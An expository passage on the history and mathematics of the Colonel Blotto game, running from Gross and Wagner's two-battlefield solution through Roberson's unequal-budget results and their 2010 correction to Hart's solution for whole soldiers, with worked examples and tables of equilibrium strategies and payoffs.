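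The stronger player's exact bids matter less than the gaps between them. Bids of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would also work, but 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are too far apart. A weaker player could then bid 0.15 on the first battlefield and about 0.517 on the second and always win exactly one battlefield, for a share of 1/2.

### Why the bids are isolated

In Borel's game the bids are spread over a whole interval, but here the weaker player does worse by spreading them that way. If y is uniform on [0, 2/3], the stronger player can bid 1/2 on each battlefield and win both whenever y is between 1/6 and 1/2. This happens half the time, so the weaker player's average share is only 1/4.

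The difference comes from the number of free choices. A player who spends the whole budget on two battlefields chooses only one number, because the first bid determines the second. The weaker player is therefore choosing points on a line, and does best to space them so that no single allocation by the opponent wins both battlefields against two of them. With three battlefields, a player chooses two numbers, since the first bid leaves open how to divide the rest. The player can use that freedom to make each of the three bids uniformly distributed, as in the disk solution. In general, n battlefields leave n − 1 free numbers, although this is not enough to reach the Lotto marginals when the budgets are very unequal.

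At these budgets the weaker player has no other optimal strategy. Suppose the stronger player bids just above 0, just above 1/3 or just above 2/3. Together these three bids catch practically every possible y, and none of them may catch more than a third of the probability, so each must catch exactly a third. The same holds when the bids exceed 0, 1/3 and 2/3 by any amount up to 1/3, however small, so all the probability must lie on those three points.

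The stronger player, by contrast, has many optimal strategies, some of them continuous. One is to draw x uniformly from [0, 1]. Every interval of length 1/3 then has probability 1/3, so this strategy also wins both battlefields a third of the time.

### Other budgets and unequal values

The same argument works for any b below 1, with 1 − b in place of 1/3. The weaker player wants as many bids as possible between 0 and b, spaced at least 1 − b apart. The stronger player wants as few bids as possible, with gaps of at most 1 − b, such that no y is safe against all of them. Both can do this with m bids, where m is 1/(1 − b) rounded down. If each player chooses among their m bids with equal probability, the stronger player wins both battlefields with probability 1/m, which is also the margin. The weaker player's share is (m − 1)/(2m).

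| Weaker player's budget b | m | Weaker player's share | Lotto share, b/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 1 | 0 | below 0.25 |
| from 1/2 to just below 2/3 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.333 |
| from 2/3 to just below 3/4 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.333 to 0.375 |
| from 3/4 to just below 4/5 | 4 | 3/8 | 0.375 to 0.4 |

With two battlefields, the weaker player's share rises in steps as its budget b grows. Raising b from 0.67 to 0.74 leaves the share at 1/3, but raising it to 0.75 increases the share to 3/8. In the Lotto game, any increase in b raises the share. At the start of each step the Blotto share equals the Lotto share, b/2, so there are isolated budgets below 2/n at which hard budget limits do not reduce the weaker player's share.

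The tie rule matters only at those budgets. If the stronger player won all ties, a weaker player with exactly 2/3 would get 1/4 instead of 1/3, because a bid of 1/3 by the stronger player would win both battlefields against two of the three allocations. This sensitivity to ties is also why a fine grid of bids can give a misleading answer with two battlefields, as Bichler and Ghosh show.

Gross and Wagner's solution also allows the battlefields to differ in value. Let the first be the more valuable, and let c = v_2/v_1. The players still use m bids each, but no longer with equal chance. From one bid on the first battlefield to the next higher one, the weaker player's probability is multiplied by c and the stronger player's is divided by c. The margin is

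v_1 × (1 + c^m) / (1 + c + c² + … + c^(m−1)).

With equal values, c is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/m.

With battlefield values of 2/3 and 1/3 and the same budgets of 1 and 2/3, the weaker player bids 0, 1/3 and 2/3 on the more valuable battlefield with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The stronger player can bid 0.2, 0.533 and 0.867 there with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. On average, the stronger player wins 5/7 of the total value and the weaker player 2/7, a margin of 3/7. The weaker player concedes the more valuable battlefield more than half the time and puts everything on the other. Contesting the more valuable one more often would be a mistake, because the stronger player usually defends it heavily.

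### All the equilibria with two battlefields

Gross and Wagner gave one family of optimal strategies for each two-battlefield game. Macdonell and Mastronardi (2015) described all the optimal strategies in *Waging simple wars*. An earlier version was part of Mastronardi's doctoral dissertation, *Strategic Political Resource Allocation* (2009), which treats how parties divide campaign money among congressional districts as a possible Blotto game.

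A blog post, *Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count*, explains their graphical method. The horizontal axis shows the bid on the first battlefield and the vertical axis shows the bid on the second, so the two budgets are parallel diagonal lines. One path starts where the weaker player's line meets the horizontal axis, goes straight up to the stronger player's line, then left to the weaker player's line, then up again, and continues until it leaves the graph. A second path starts where the weaker player's line meets the vertical axis and alternates between right and down in the same way. Once extended to the axes, the paths cut off small triangles under the two budget lines, and these triangles contain all the allocations used in equilibrium.

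For b = 0.7 and equal values, each player has three triangles. On each battlefield, the weaker player's bids lie between 0 and 0.1, between 0.3 and 0.4, or between 0.6 and 0.7. The stronger player's bids lie between 0.1 and 0.3, between 0.4 and 0.6, or between 0.7 and 0.9. Since their ranges do not overlap, only the choice of triangle affects the result, and each player chooses each triangle a third of the time. At b = 2/3, the weaker player's triangles shrink to the three points found above.

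Because these are triangles rather than pieces of the budget lines, a player can sometimes leave part of the budget unspent without doing worse. With b = 0.7, the weaker player can use (0, 0.7), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0) with equal probability. The second allocation leaves 0.1 unspent, yet the stronger player cannot win both battlefields more than a third of the time.

Choosing the right triangles equally often is not sufficient for an equilibrium, because the positions inside the triangles must also fit together. At b = 2/3, the bids 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are unsafe even though each lies in a different one of the stronger player's triangles. Suppose the stronger player spends everything and never bids exactly 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 on the first battlefield. Each third of the range from 0 to 1 must then contain a third of the probability. The probability within any given distance of a third's lower end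 must also not decrease from one third to the next. The bids 0.7/3, 1.5/3 and 2.3/3 meet this condition because they lie 0.7/3, 0.5/3 and 0.3/3 above those ends. The uniform strategy also meets it, because its distribution is the same in every third.

This completed the continuous two-battlefield game 65 years after the memorandum. Whole soldiers need a separate analysis even with only two battlefields.

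### Early attempts at computation

Military planners also had to deal with games that had more than two battlefields and unequal forces, for which the memorandum gave no formula. Beale and Heselden (1962), in *An approximate method of solving Blotto games*, replaced the original game with one about the mean force that each side sends to each battlefield. As Dziubiński describes it, the players in this auxiliary game have to meet their budgets only in expectation. Beale and Heselden thus used the central idea of the General Lotto game 18 years before Bell and Cover's paper and 46 years before Hart's. Their method is approximate because its strategies may break the original game's hard budgets.

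According to Dziubiński, Penn built partly on this approach in 1971 with a "generalized multiplier method" that applies to a large class of games. A multiplier is the value of one more unit of a limited resource, like λ in the Lotto game. In 1968, Eisen and Le Mat had already written a computer program that combined Penn's technique with fictitious play, a procedure in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the opponent's past choices. In finite zero-sum games, the players' average behaviour approaches optimal play over time.

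None of these authors dealt with computational complexity, as Dziubiński points out. This is unsurprising, since computer scientists only began to treat polynomial time as the mark of an efficient algorithm in the mid-1960s. People working on military problems wanted usable answers for particular cases. A program that converged on those cases was good enough, and they didn't need to know how its running time would grow with the number of soldiers or battlefields.

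The main difficulty in large games is how quickly the number of strategies grows. There are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 soldiers among ten battlefields, so no computer of the time could have listed them all. No one knew until 2016 whether an exact method could avoid listing every strategy.

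## 2006: Roberson's solution for unequal budgets and equal battlefields

By the early 1970s there were exact solutions of the continuous game for two battlefields with any budgets, but for three or more equal battlefields only if the budgets were equal. For three or more equal battlefields with unequal budgets, the stronger player could use Gross and Wagner's polygon strategy to secure a share of 1 − b/2, but nobody had a matching strategy for the weaker player, or a full account of very unequal budgets, where the stronger player can get more than 1 − b/2. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2009), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, credit Friedman with a partial solution in 1958.

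The economist Brian Roberson supplied the rest in a 2006 article called *The Colonel Blotto Game*. It gives the weaker player's share for every b when there are at least three equal battlefields. Paarporn and Marden call the article a breakthrough and say it led to much applied work on cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and economic competition.

### Auctions and copulas

As in the Lotto game, Roberson first looks for the marginals by treating each battlefield as an all-pay auction, where both bidders pay what they bid. For b above 2/n, *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) gives the prize for winning a battlefield, measured in units of budget, as 2/n for the weaker player and 2/(nb) for the stronger.

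With five battlefields and b = 0.6, each battlefield is a prize worth 0.4 to the weaker player and 0.667 to the stronger. The weaker player values it less because an extra unit of budget would win them 0.5 of the total value elsewhere, compared with 0.3 for the stronger player. In an all-pay auction with these prizes, neither player bids above 0.4, and the weaker player bids zero 40% of the time. These bid distributions are the same as the General Lotto marginals.

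Roberson then couples the marginals with a copula, which is a joint distribution of n numbers that are each uniform between 0 and 1. A copula describes only how the numbers move together. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution function H with marginals F_1, …, F_n has the form

H(x_1, …, x_n) = C(F_1(x_1), …, F_n(x_n))

for some copula C. Conversely, putting any marginals into any copula gives a joint distribution with those marginals. To draw from it, a player draws the n uniform numbers from the copula and converts each into the bid at which that battlefield's F reaches the number.

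If two bids are each uniform between 0 and 1, the copula C(u, w) = u × w makes them independent, so their total can be anything from 0 to 2. The copula C(u, w) = max(u + w − 1, 0) makes each bid equal 1 minus the other, so the total is always 1. Keeping the total constant is harder with three bids, because they cannot all be exact opposites of one another. Borel's disk gives one way to do it.

According to Kovenock and Roberson, a major part of Roberson's proof consists of showing that some copula keeps every draw within the budget.

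### The weaker player's share

*Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008) restates Roberson's results for all budgets. The results below are scaled so that the larger budget and the total value of the battlefields are both 1.

| Weaker player's budget b | Weaker player's share | Share with five battlefields |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/n | 0 | 0 for b below 0.2 |
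| between 1/n and 1/(n − 1) | (2m − 2)/(mn²) | steps from 0.04 towards 0.08 |
| from 1/(n − 1) to 2/n | 2/n − 2/(n²b) | from 0.08 to 0.2 |
| from 2/n to 1 | b/2 | from 0.2 to 0.5 |

Here m is b/(1 − (n − 1)b), rounded up to a whole number.

For b below 2/n, the formulas use the rule that the stronger player wins ties. The stronger player can then be sure of winning a battlefield by bidding exactly b, the weaker player's whole budget. If the players split ties instead, the stronger player has to bid slightly more than b, which changes the shares only at the isolated budgets where they jump. With three battlefields and b = 2/5, for example, the weaker player's share is 1/9 if the stronger player wins ties and 4/27 if the players split them.

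The ranges below 2/n shrink as the number of battlefields grows. With 100 battlefields, the share is exactly b/2 for any weaker player with at least 2% of the opponent's budget.

### Budgets of at least 2/n

With five battlefields and b = 0.6, the stronger player's bids are each uniform on [0, 0.4], and the five-sided polygon gives a coupling of these bids. On each battlefield, the weaker player must bid 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise bid uniformly on [0, 0.4], while always spending 0.6 in total.

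One way to do this uses Borel's disk. The weaker player picks three of the five battlefields at random and plays the disk solution on them with a budget of 0.6 instead of 1. Each of the three bids is then uniform on [0, 0.4], and together they always total 0.6. Each battlefield is among the chosen three with probability 3/5, so each battlefield's bid has the required distribution. The earlier draw from the disk, with s = 0.8 and θ = 40°, becomes bids of about 0.077, 0.172 and 0.350, with nothing on the other two battlefields. The weaker player's share is 0.30.

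The same idea works whenever n × b is a whole number of at least 2. The weaker player chooses that many battlefields at random and uses a polygon with the same number of sides, or a pair of bids Z and b − Z if the number is 2. With b = 0.5 and five battlefields, the weaker player must contest 2.5 battlefields on average, so the number has to vary from draw to draw and the coupling is more complicated. Roberson proved that a suitable coupling exists for every b in this range.

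Roberson also proved the converse for b above 2/n, that every equilibrium strategy has these marginals. This settled Gross and Wagner's conjecture about equal budgets. The proof uses the fact that in a constant-sum game, any optimal strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy of the other. Every allocation that the weaker player's disk strategy uses must therefore yield the same payoff against every optimal strategy of the stronger player.

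Suppose for simplicity that the stronger player's marginals are smooth. If the weaker player moves a tiny amount from one of the three bids to another, the expected winnings must not change, so the stronger player's distribution functions must be equally steep at both bids. Because the third bid can make up the difference, these two bids can take many combinations of values. The functions must then have the same slope everywhere, so they are straight lines and the stronger player's bids are uniformly distributed.

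### From 1/(n − 1) to 2/n

With five battlefields and b = 0.3, the Lotto marginals would require the weaker player to bid up to 0.4 on one battlefield, which is more than the whole budget. Instead, the weaker player bids 0 on any given battlefield with probability 1 − 2/n and otherwise bids uniformly on [0, b]. The player can do this by picking two battlefields at random, drawing Z uniformly from [0, 0.3], and bidding Z on one and 0.3 − Z on the other. The hard budget thus makes the player contest more battlefields with smaller bids than in the Lotto game, where the same player would contest 1.5 battlefields on average.

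The stronger player has no reason to bid above b. The new marginal puts probability 2/(nb) − 1 on a bid of exactly b and spreads the rest uniformly between 0 and b. For n = 5 and b = 0.3, the stronger player bids 0.3 on a given battlefield a third of the time, which guarantees a win there, and otherwise bids uniformly between 0 and 0.3.

Each player's guarantee follows as in the Lotto game. A weaker player's bid of y below 0.3 wins with probability 2.22y, and a bid of 0.3 wins with probability 2/3. However the weaker player divides the budget, they therefore win at most two thirds of a battlefield on average, a share of 0.133, compared with 0.15 in the Lotto game. A positive bid of x by the stronger player, up to 0.3, wins with probability 0.6 + 1.33x. With a budget of 1 over five battlefields, the stronger player therefore wins at most 4.33 battlefields on average, a share of 0.867. The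 two shares add up to 1.

The stronger player still needs a coupling. Here is one for this example:

| Probability | The five bids before shifting |
|---|---|
| 3/9 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 |
| 4/9 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 |
| 2/9 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |

The stronger player picks a row with the given probability and keeps its bids of 0.30 unchanged. Every row has an even number of smaller bids, so the player can pair them. For each pair, the player draws a number uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, adds it to one bid and subtracts it from the other. The player then assigns the five bids to the battlefields in random order.

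Each row adds up to 1, and the shifts within a pair cancel, so the total is always 1. The shifts spread a bid of 0.05 uniformly between 0 and 0.1, a bid of 0.15 between 0.1 and 0.2, and a bid of 0.25 between 0.2 and 0.3. On average, a draw contains 15/9 bids of exactly 0.30 and 10/9 bids in each of the three intervals. Dividing by the five battlefields gives a probability of 1/3 for 0.30 and 2/9 for each interval, which matches the required marginal.

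### Just above 1/n

Below 1/(n − 1), the stronger player can no longer use marginals of this kind, because they require some bids arbitrarily close to 0. If that player spends everything and never bids more than b, any n − 1 of the bids total at most (n − 1)b. The remaining bid is therefore at least r = 1 − (n − 1)b, which is now above zero.

With five battlefields and b = 0.22, r is 0.12. In equilibrium, the weaker player puts all 0.22 on one battlefield chosen at random. The stronger player bids 0.22 on four battlefields and the remaining 0.12 on the fifth, also chosen at random. The weaker player wins one battlefield if the two choices coincide, which happens a fifth of the time, so its expected share of the battlefields is 0.04. In the Lotto game it would be 0.11. The stronger player needs to bid at least 0.11 on the fifth battlefield, because otherwise the weaker player could split its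 budget between two battlefields and double its chance of winning one.

As b grows, the weaker player gains further options. The number m in the formula is b/r rounded up. The weaker player again bids 0 on n − 2 battlefields chosen at random, and divides the budget between the other two in one of m equally likely ways:

(0, b), (b/(m − 1), b − b/(m − 1)), …, (b, 0).

The stronger player bids b on n − 2 battlefields and divides the rest between the last two in one of m equally likely ways. The possible bids on those two range from r to b in equal steps.

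For b = 0.23, r is 0.08 and m is 3. The weaker player's pair of bids is (0, 0.23), (0.115, 0.115) or (0.23, 0), and the stronger player's is (0.08, 0.23), (0.155, 0.155) or (0.23, 0.08). On each battlefield, the weaker player bids 0 with probability 11/15, and 0.115 or 0.23 with probability 2/15 each. The stronger player bids 0.23 with probability 11/15, and 0.155 or 0.08 with probability 2/15 each. The weaker player's share is 4/75, or about 0.053.

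*The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) describes an equilibrium of this type as an extension of Gross and Wagner's solution for two battlefields. Setting n = 2 in the formula gives (m − 1)/(2m), Gross and Wagner's 1950 share. The share rises in steps, as it does with two battlefields. As b approaches 1/(n − 1), m grows without limit and the share approaches 2/n², the value at which the formula for the next range begins.

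### Why the weaker player abandons battlefields

When b is at least 1/n, the weaker player leaves some battlefields empty at random, while the stronger player sends a random, positive amount to every battlefield. Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker player's behaviour "guerrilla warfare" and the stronger player's "stochastic complete coverage".

The weaker player concentrates the budget because large bids on a few battlefields force the stronger player to bid high on all five. If the weaker player always spread the budget evenly, the opponent could bid 0.2 everywhere, and the weaker player would soon win nothing. Concentrating does no better than spreading evenly against the stronger player's equilibrium strategy. For b = 0.3, five bids of 0.06 give the same payoff, 0.133, as two bids of 0.15. The choice of battlefields has to be random, since an opponent who knew the empty ones could move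 nearly everything to the others.

The lump of probability at 0 depends on the rule that the higher bid always wins. Friedman also analysed a version in which a player's chance of winning a battlefield equals that player's share of the total bid on it. With equal battlefields, both players then divide their budgets evenly, without randomising.

Chowdhury and colleagues had 128 students play both versions for money. In the version where the higher bid wins, one player had 200 tokens and the other had 120 to divide among eight boxes in each of 15 rounds. Since b is 0.6, Roberson's solution predicts that the weaker player leaves each box empty 40% of the time, that all other bids range up to 50 tokens, and that the stronger player's average share is 0.70. Stronger players averaged 0.71, and weaker players did often leave boxes empty.

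The shares alone are weak evidence of equilibrium play, because almost any allocation earns the predicted share against an opponent who plays optimally. The bids fit the prediction less closely. The stronger players' bids on a box had a standard deviation of 11 to 12.5 tokens, compared with 14.4 for a uniform distribution up to 50. Players also tended to repeat their bids on a box from one round to the next when opponents changed every round. They did so less against a fixed opponent, who could have learned to exploit the habit.

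### The correction of 2010

Roberson had claimed a full description of the equilibrium marginals in the doctoral dissertation, *The Colonel Blotto game with applications*. The article limited the claim to most budgets, and *Errata* (Roberson 2010) narrowed it again. The article had presented both players' marginals as unique for b between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, but the correction keeps this result only for the weaker player. The stronger player's marginals given above are sufficient for an equilibrium, but others may work too. The payoffs are still unique because the game is constant-sum.

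The stronger player has other options, including a simpler strategy for five battlefields and b = 0.3. That player bids 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 with probability 1/3, and 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with probability 2/3, assigning the bids to battlefields in random order. Each battlefield then receives 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 with equal probability, so the marginals consist of three isolated bids instead of a continuous range. A weaker player with 0.3 can bid enough to beat 0.1 on two battlefields, with a 1/3 chance of winning each, or enough to beat 0.2 on one battlefield, with a 2/3 chance of winning it. Either way, the weaker player wins two thirds of a battlefield on average, for the same share of 0.133.

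The uniqueness argument fails here because the weaker player contests exactly two battlefields on every draw, with bids of y and 0.3 − y. For the weaker player to gain nothing by moving a small amount between them, the stronger player's distribution must be equally steep at y and at 0.3 − y. Without a third bid, this condition doesn't link the slope at those two points to the slope anywhere else, so the slope need not be the same everywhere. Roberson traces the mistake to the assumption that the stronger player's marginals must be continuous, which is not necessary once b is 2/n or less.

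The correction also moves the case b = 2/n out of the range where both players' marginals are unique. At that budget the stronger player does not need to randomise, though the weaker player still does. If the stronger player bids 1/n on every battlefield, a weaker player with 2/n can beat at most one of those bids or tie two of them, and so wins a share of at most 1/n, which is b/2.

Kovenock and Roberson's January 2008 paper on alliances gives the theorem in its uncorrected form, in which both sets of marginals are unique. The error does not affect the paper's results about payoffs.

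### Alliances and unspent budgets

Kovenock and Roberson used the payoff formulas to study two allies who face a common opponent in separate Blotto games. The opponent sees the allies' budgets, then divides a budget of 1 between the games. They assume each game has very many battlefields, so the weaker side gets b/2 of the game's value, where b is the weaker side's budget divided by the stronger side's.

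They found that an ally can gain by giving resources away. Suppose the two games are worth the same and the allies have budgets of 0.1 and 0.9. The opponent's best division is 0.3 against the poorer ally and 0.7 against the richer, which gives the allies shares of about 0.167 and 0.611. If the richer ally gives 0.1 to the poorer, the opponent also moves 0.1 to the poorer ally's game. The shares rise to 0.25 and 0.625, so both allies gain without any promise of repayment. They suggest this may help explain American aid to the Soviet Union in the Second World War. If the opponent had to divide its budget before the transfer, and so could not respond to it, no ally would gain by giving.

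Roberson and Kvasov changed the game so that players keep whatever budget they do not bid, instead of losing it. How much they spend depends on how valuable the battlefields are compared with the budget. With five battlefields and budgets of 1 and 0.6, both players spend only 0.5 if each battlefield is worth 0.2. If each is worth 0.3, the weaker player spends all 0.6 and the stronger about 0.67. The stronger player spends the full budget only if each battlefield is worth at least 2/3, which is that player's value for winning one in the all-pay auction. As long as the amounts spent are not too unequal, the equilibrium marginals have the same form as in the ordinary game, with those amounts in place of the budgets.

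### What the solution leaves out

Roberson's formulas apply only when all battlefields have the same value. Kovenock and Roberson note that the solution for b above 2/n also extends to unequal values if every value occurs on at least three battlefields, but most games with unequal values don't meet this condition.

Even for equal battlefields, there is no complete list of equilibrium strategies. For b above 2/n, a strategy is optimal exactly when it has the right marginals and stays within the budget. This condition makes it easy to test a proposed strategy, but does not provide a way to find all the strategies that satisfy it. For example, Weinstein's one-dimensional construction also works for more than three battlefields and gives an alternative to the polygon strategy. For b below 1/(n − 1), Roberson gives one pair of equilibrium strategies and the unique payoffs, but does not describe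 the other equilibria.

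## 2008: Hart's solution for equal armies of whole soldiers

Every exact solution up to Roberson's lets a player send any fraction of a budget to a battlefield, but soldiers can't be divided. The game theorist Sergiu Hart solved the discrete game, in which players allocate whole soldiers, for equal armies of any size and battlefields of equal value. His paper appeared in 2008, though he first circulated it in October 2006, the year of Roberson's article. Hart thanks Judith Avrahami and Yaakov Kareev, who were studying how people allocate resources in competition, for raising the problem.

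### What changes with whole soldiers

The discrete game has finitely many allocations, so von Neumann's theorem applies. The difficulty is finding strategies that guarantee equal armies an even split.

Rounding a continuous solution does not work. For an army of six, the draw from Borel's disk with bids of 0.129, 0.287 and 0.584 becomes 0.77, 1.72 and 3.50 soldiers. These round to 1, 2 and 4, which add up to seven.

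Ties also become common with whole soldiers. In the continuous game, two players whose bids spread over an interval almost never tie. If both players put 0, 2 and 4 soldiers on three battlefields in random order, on average they tie on one battlefield per round. An extra soldier can turn a loss into a tie or a tie into a win, and either change is worth half a battlefield.

Some strategies are impossible because soldiers can't be divided. A player with seven soldiers can't split them equally among three battlefields, and can't send an even number to every battlefield without leaving at least one soldier unused.

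### Colonel Lotto and discrete General Lotto

Hart approached the Blotto game through two simpler games. In one, the Colonel Lotto game, each player divides an army into n unlabelled groups, and chance decides which groups meet. A player's margin is the average result over all n² pairings of their groups with the opponent's, where a win counts 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If one player chooses groups of 4, 2 and 0 and the other chooses 4, 1 and 1, the first player wins four of the nine pairings, loses four and ties one, so the margin is zero.

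Colonel Lotto has the same value as Colonel Blotto because a Blotto player can imitate the random matching. The player divides the army into groups and assigns them to the battlefields in random order. Whatever the opponent's allocation, each group is equally likely to meet each of the opponent's groups, so the expected margin is the same as in Colonel Lotto. A player can therefore guarantee at least as much in Blotto as in Colonel Lotto. Since this holds for both players and the game is zero-sum, the two values are equal. The argument works only if the battlefields have equal value, because otherwise it matters where each group goes.

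Ignoring the order of the groups also makes the game much smaller. Six soldiers on three battlefields have 28 allocations but only seven divisions into groups. For 120 soldiers on six battlefields, Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024) count 234,531,275 allocations and 436,140 divisions in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*. *Efficient Method for Finding Optimal Strategies in Chopstick Auctions with Uniform Objects Values*, by Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński, extends Hart's shuffling argument to contests in which the payoff need not be proportional to the number of battlefields won.

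The discrete General Lotto game drops the hard budget, like the continuous version, but keeps the whole numbers. Each player chooses a probability distribution over 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a prescribed average. If X and Y are the numbers they draw, the first player's margin is

P(X > Y) − P(X < Y).

Every division of an army gives such a distribution. For example, dividing six soldiers into groups of 4, 1 and 1 corresponds to bidding 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, for an average of 2. A mixed strategy over several divisions gives a mixture of their distributions. It implements a given distribution if each group size occurs with the probability that distribution assigns to it, averaged over the battlefields and the player's random choices of division.

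Some General Lotto strategies have no implementation. For instance, a player with six soldiers can't implement a distribution that puts any probability on 7. But if both strategies in a General Lotto equilibrium have implementations, those implementations are also an equilibrium of Colonel Lotto, for the same reason as in the continuous game. They become an equilibrium of Colonel Blotto once the players assign their groups to battlefields at random.

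### The even and odd distributions

Suppose each army has an average of m soldiers per battlefield, where m is a whole number. Hart's solution uses two distributions:

- The even distribution gives probability 1/(m + 1) to each of 0, 2, 4, …, 2m.
- The odd distribution gives probability 1/m to each of 1, 3, 5, …, 2m − 1.

The even and odd distributions both have an average of m. For m = 2, a player bids 0, 2 or 4 under the even distribution and 1 or 3 under the odd one.

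Against the even distribution, every extra soldier gains the same amount, up to a bid of 2m + 1. Raising an even bid by one turns a possible tie into a win, and raising an odd bid by one turns a possible loss into a tie. In both cases the opponent makes the relevant bid with probability 1/(m + 1), so the expected margin on that battlefield rises by 1/(m + 1). A bid of x therefore earns

(x − m)/(m + 1)

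for x up to 2m + 1. A larger bid still earns only 1, which is less than the formula gives. Against the odd distribution, the corresponding formula is (x − m)/m, which is exact up to x = 2m and too generous above it.

An opponent with an equal army also averages m soldiers per battlefield. The average of x − m across the battlefields is therefore zero, so no allocation gives the opponent a positive margin against either distribution.

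With three battlefields and six soldiers per player, m is 2. The player can assign bids of 0, 2 and 4 to the battlefields in random order. The table shows what each bid by the opponent earns on a battlefield.

| Opponent's bid x | Against 0, 2 and 4 | Expected margin | x/3 − 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one tie, two losses | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| 1 | one win, two losses | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| 2 | one win, one tie, one loss | 0 | 0 |
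| 3 | two wins, one loss | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | two wins, one tie | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | three wins | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | three wins | 1 | 4/3 |

A bid of x earns at most x/3 − 2/3. The opponent's three bids add up to 6, so their total is at most 6/3 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. Only (6, 0, 0) earns less than 0, with an average margin of −1/9 per battlefield, because its sixth soldier gains nothing.

Hart proved that when both players have the same whole-number average, the optimal General Lotto strategies are exactly the even distribution, the odd distribution and their mixtures. Dziubiński and Jahn, in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*, apply these results to all-pay auctions. They show that every equilibrium of such an auction with whole-number bids is also an equilibrium of the General Lotto game whose budgets are the two bidders' average bids.

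Their results show that the continuous solution can be misleading when the numbers are small. If a prize is worth 5 to one bidder and 10 to the other, the weaker bidder should bid only 0, 2 or 4, although the continuous solution spreads the bids over the whole range from 0 to 5. If the prize is worth 2 to each, it is an equilibrium for both to bid 0 and let a coin toss decide the winner. Each then expects a profit of 1, and a bidder who raises to 1 wins the prize but makes the same profit. This would not be an equilibrium in the continuous auction, because a bidder could win with a tiny raise.

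### From distributions to real allocations

If the number of battlefields, n, divides the number of soldiers, parity alone determines which of the two distributions a player can implement. The even distribution requires an even number of soldiers, because even bids have an even total. The odd distribution requires the number of soldiers to have the same parity as n, because the sum of n odd bids does. Hart showed that these conditions are also sufficient.

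The player can always implement at least one of the distributions. If the number of soldiers is odd, n must also be odd because it divides that number, so the player can implement the odd distribution. If the number of soldiers is even, the player can implement the even one.

When n is even, the construction is simple. The player groups the battlefields into pairs and divides 2m soldiers over each pair in one of the m + 1 ways

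(0, 2m), (2, 2m − 2), …, (2m, 0),

chosen with equal probability. Every even number up to 2m then appears equally often on each battlefield.

An odd number of battlefields leaves one without a partner, so the player treats three of them together and pairs the others. For 12 soldiers on three battlefields, Dziubiński sets out Hart's strategy in a form that gives five equally likely allocations:

(0, 4, 8), (2, 6, 4), (4, 8, 0), (0, 6, 6), (2, 8, 2).

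Each adds up to 12, and each of the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 appears three times in the list. After shuffling, every battlefield therefore receives each of these numbers with probability 1/5. For any even m, the allocations are

- (2i, m + 2i, 2m − 4i), with i running from 0 to m/2
- (2i, m + 2i + 2, 2m − 4i − 2), with i running from 0 to m/2 − 1.

For m = 2, these formulas give the three allocations of six soldiers used above.

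To implement the odd distribution, the player uses the even construction for an average of m − 1 and adds one soldier to every battlefield. With nine soldiers on three battlefields, 0, 2 and 4 become 1, 3 and 5. An army of nine cannot implement the even distribution on three battlefields, and an army of six cannot implement the odd one.

### Armies that do not divide evenly

When each army's size is not a multiple of n, each player averages a soldiers per battlefield, where a lies between the whole numbers m and m + 1. Hart's solution then mixes the even distribution for an average of m with the odd distribution for an average of m + 1, in the proportions that make the overall average a.

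This works because an extra soldier gains 1/(m + 1) against either distribution. Against the mixture, a bid of x earns at most (x − a)/(m + 1), so an opponent whose bids also average a cannot earn a positive margin.

Borel's 1921 note already mentioned a game of this kind, with seven soldiers on three battlefields, and Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski credit Hart with a solution. Here m is 2 and a is 7/3, so one bid in three should come from 1, 3 and 5, and the other two from 0, 2 and 4. One way to achieve this is to choose

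(1, 2, 4), (0, 3, 4) or (0, 2, 5)

with equal probability and shuffle the bids. Across the three allocations, 0, 2 and 4 appear twice each, and 1, 3 and 5 once each. A bid of x earns at most (3x − 7)/9, so three bids that add up to 7 earn at most zero. Borel's example thus had an exact solution that fits on one line, 87 years after the note.

The same strategies solve games with slightly unequal armies. If A is not a multiple of n and B is greater than n⌊A/n⌋, where ⌊A/n⌋ is A/n rounded down, both averages lie between m and m + 1. Each player mixes the two distributions to match their own average. If the weaker player averages b soldiers, the stronger player can guarantee a margin of (a − b)/(m + 1), and the weaker player can hold the stronger to the same margin. In terms of the armies, the margin is

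(A − B)/(n × (m + 1)).

In the continuous game, the stronger player's margin is (A − B)/A for such nearly equal budgets. The formula for whole soldiers replaces A in the denominator with the next multiple of n, so the margin is smaller.

With eight soldiers against seven on three battlefields, for example, the stronger player's margin is 1/9, compared with 1/8 in the continuous game. The stronger player can choose (0, 3, 5), (1, 2, 5) or (1, 3, 4) with equal probability and assign the three numbers to the battlefields at random. The weaker player can use the solution of Borel's example.

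Few unequal armies are close enough in size for this result to apply. With ten battlefields, it covers an army of 109 soldiers against any army of 101 to 108. It doesn't cover an army of 110 against any smaller army, because 110 is a multiple of ten.

### Bounds for other unequal armies

Sometimes only one player can implement an optimal General Lotto strategy in the Blotto game. This bounds the game's value from one side but does not solve the game.

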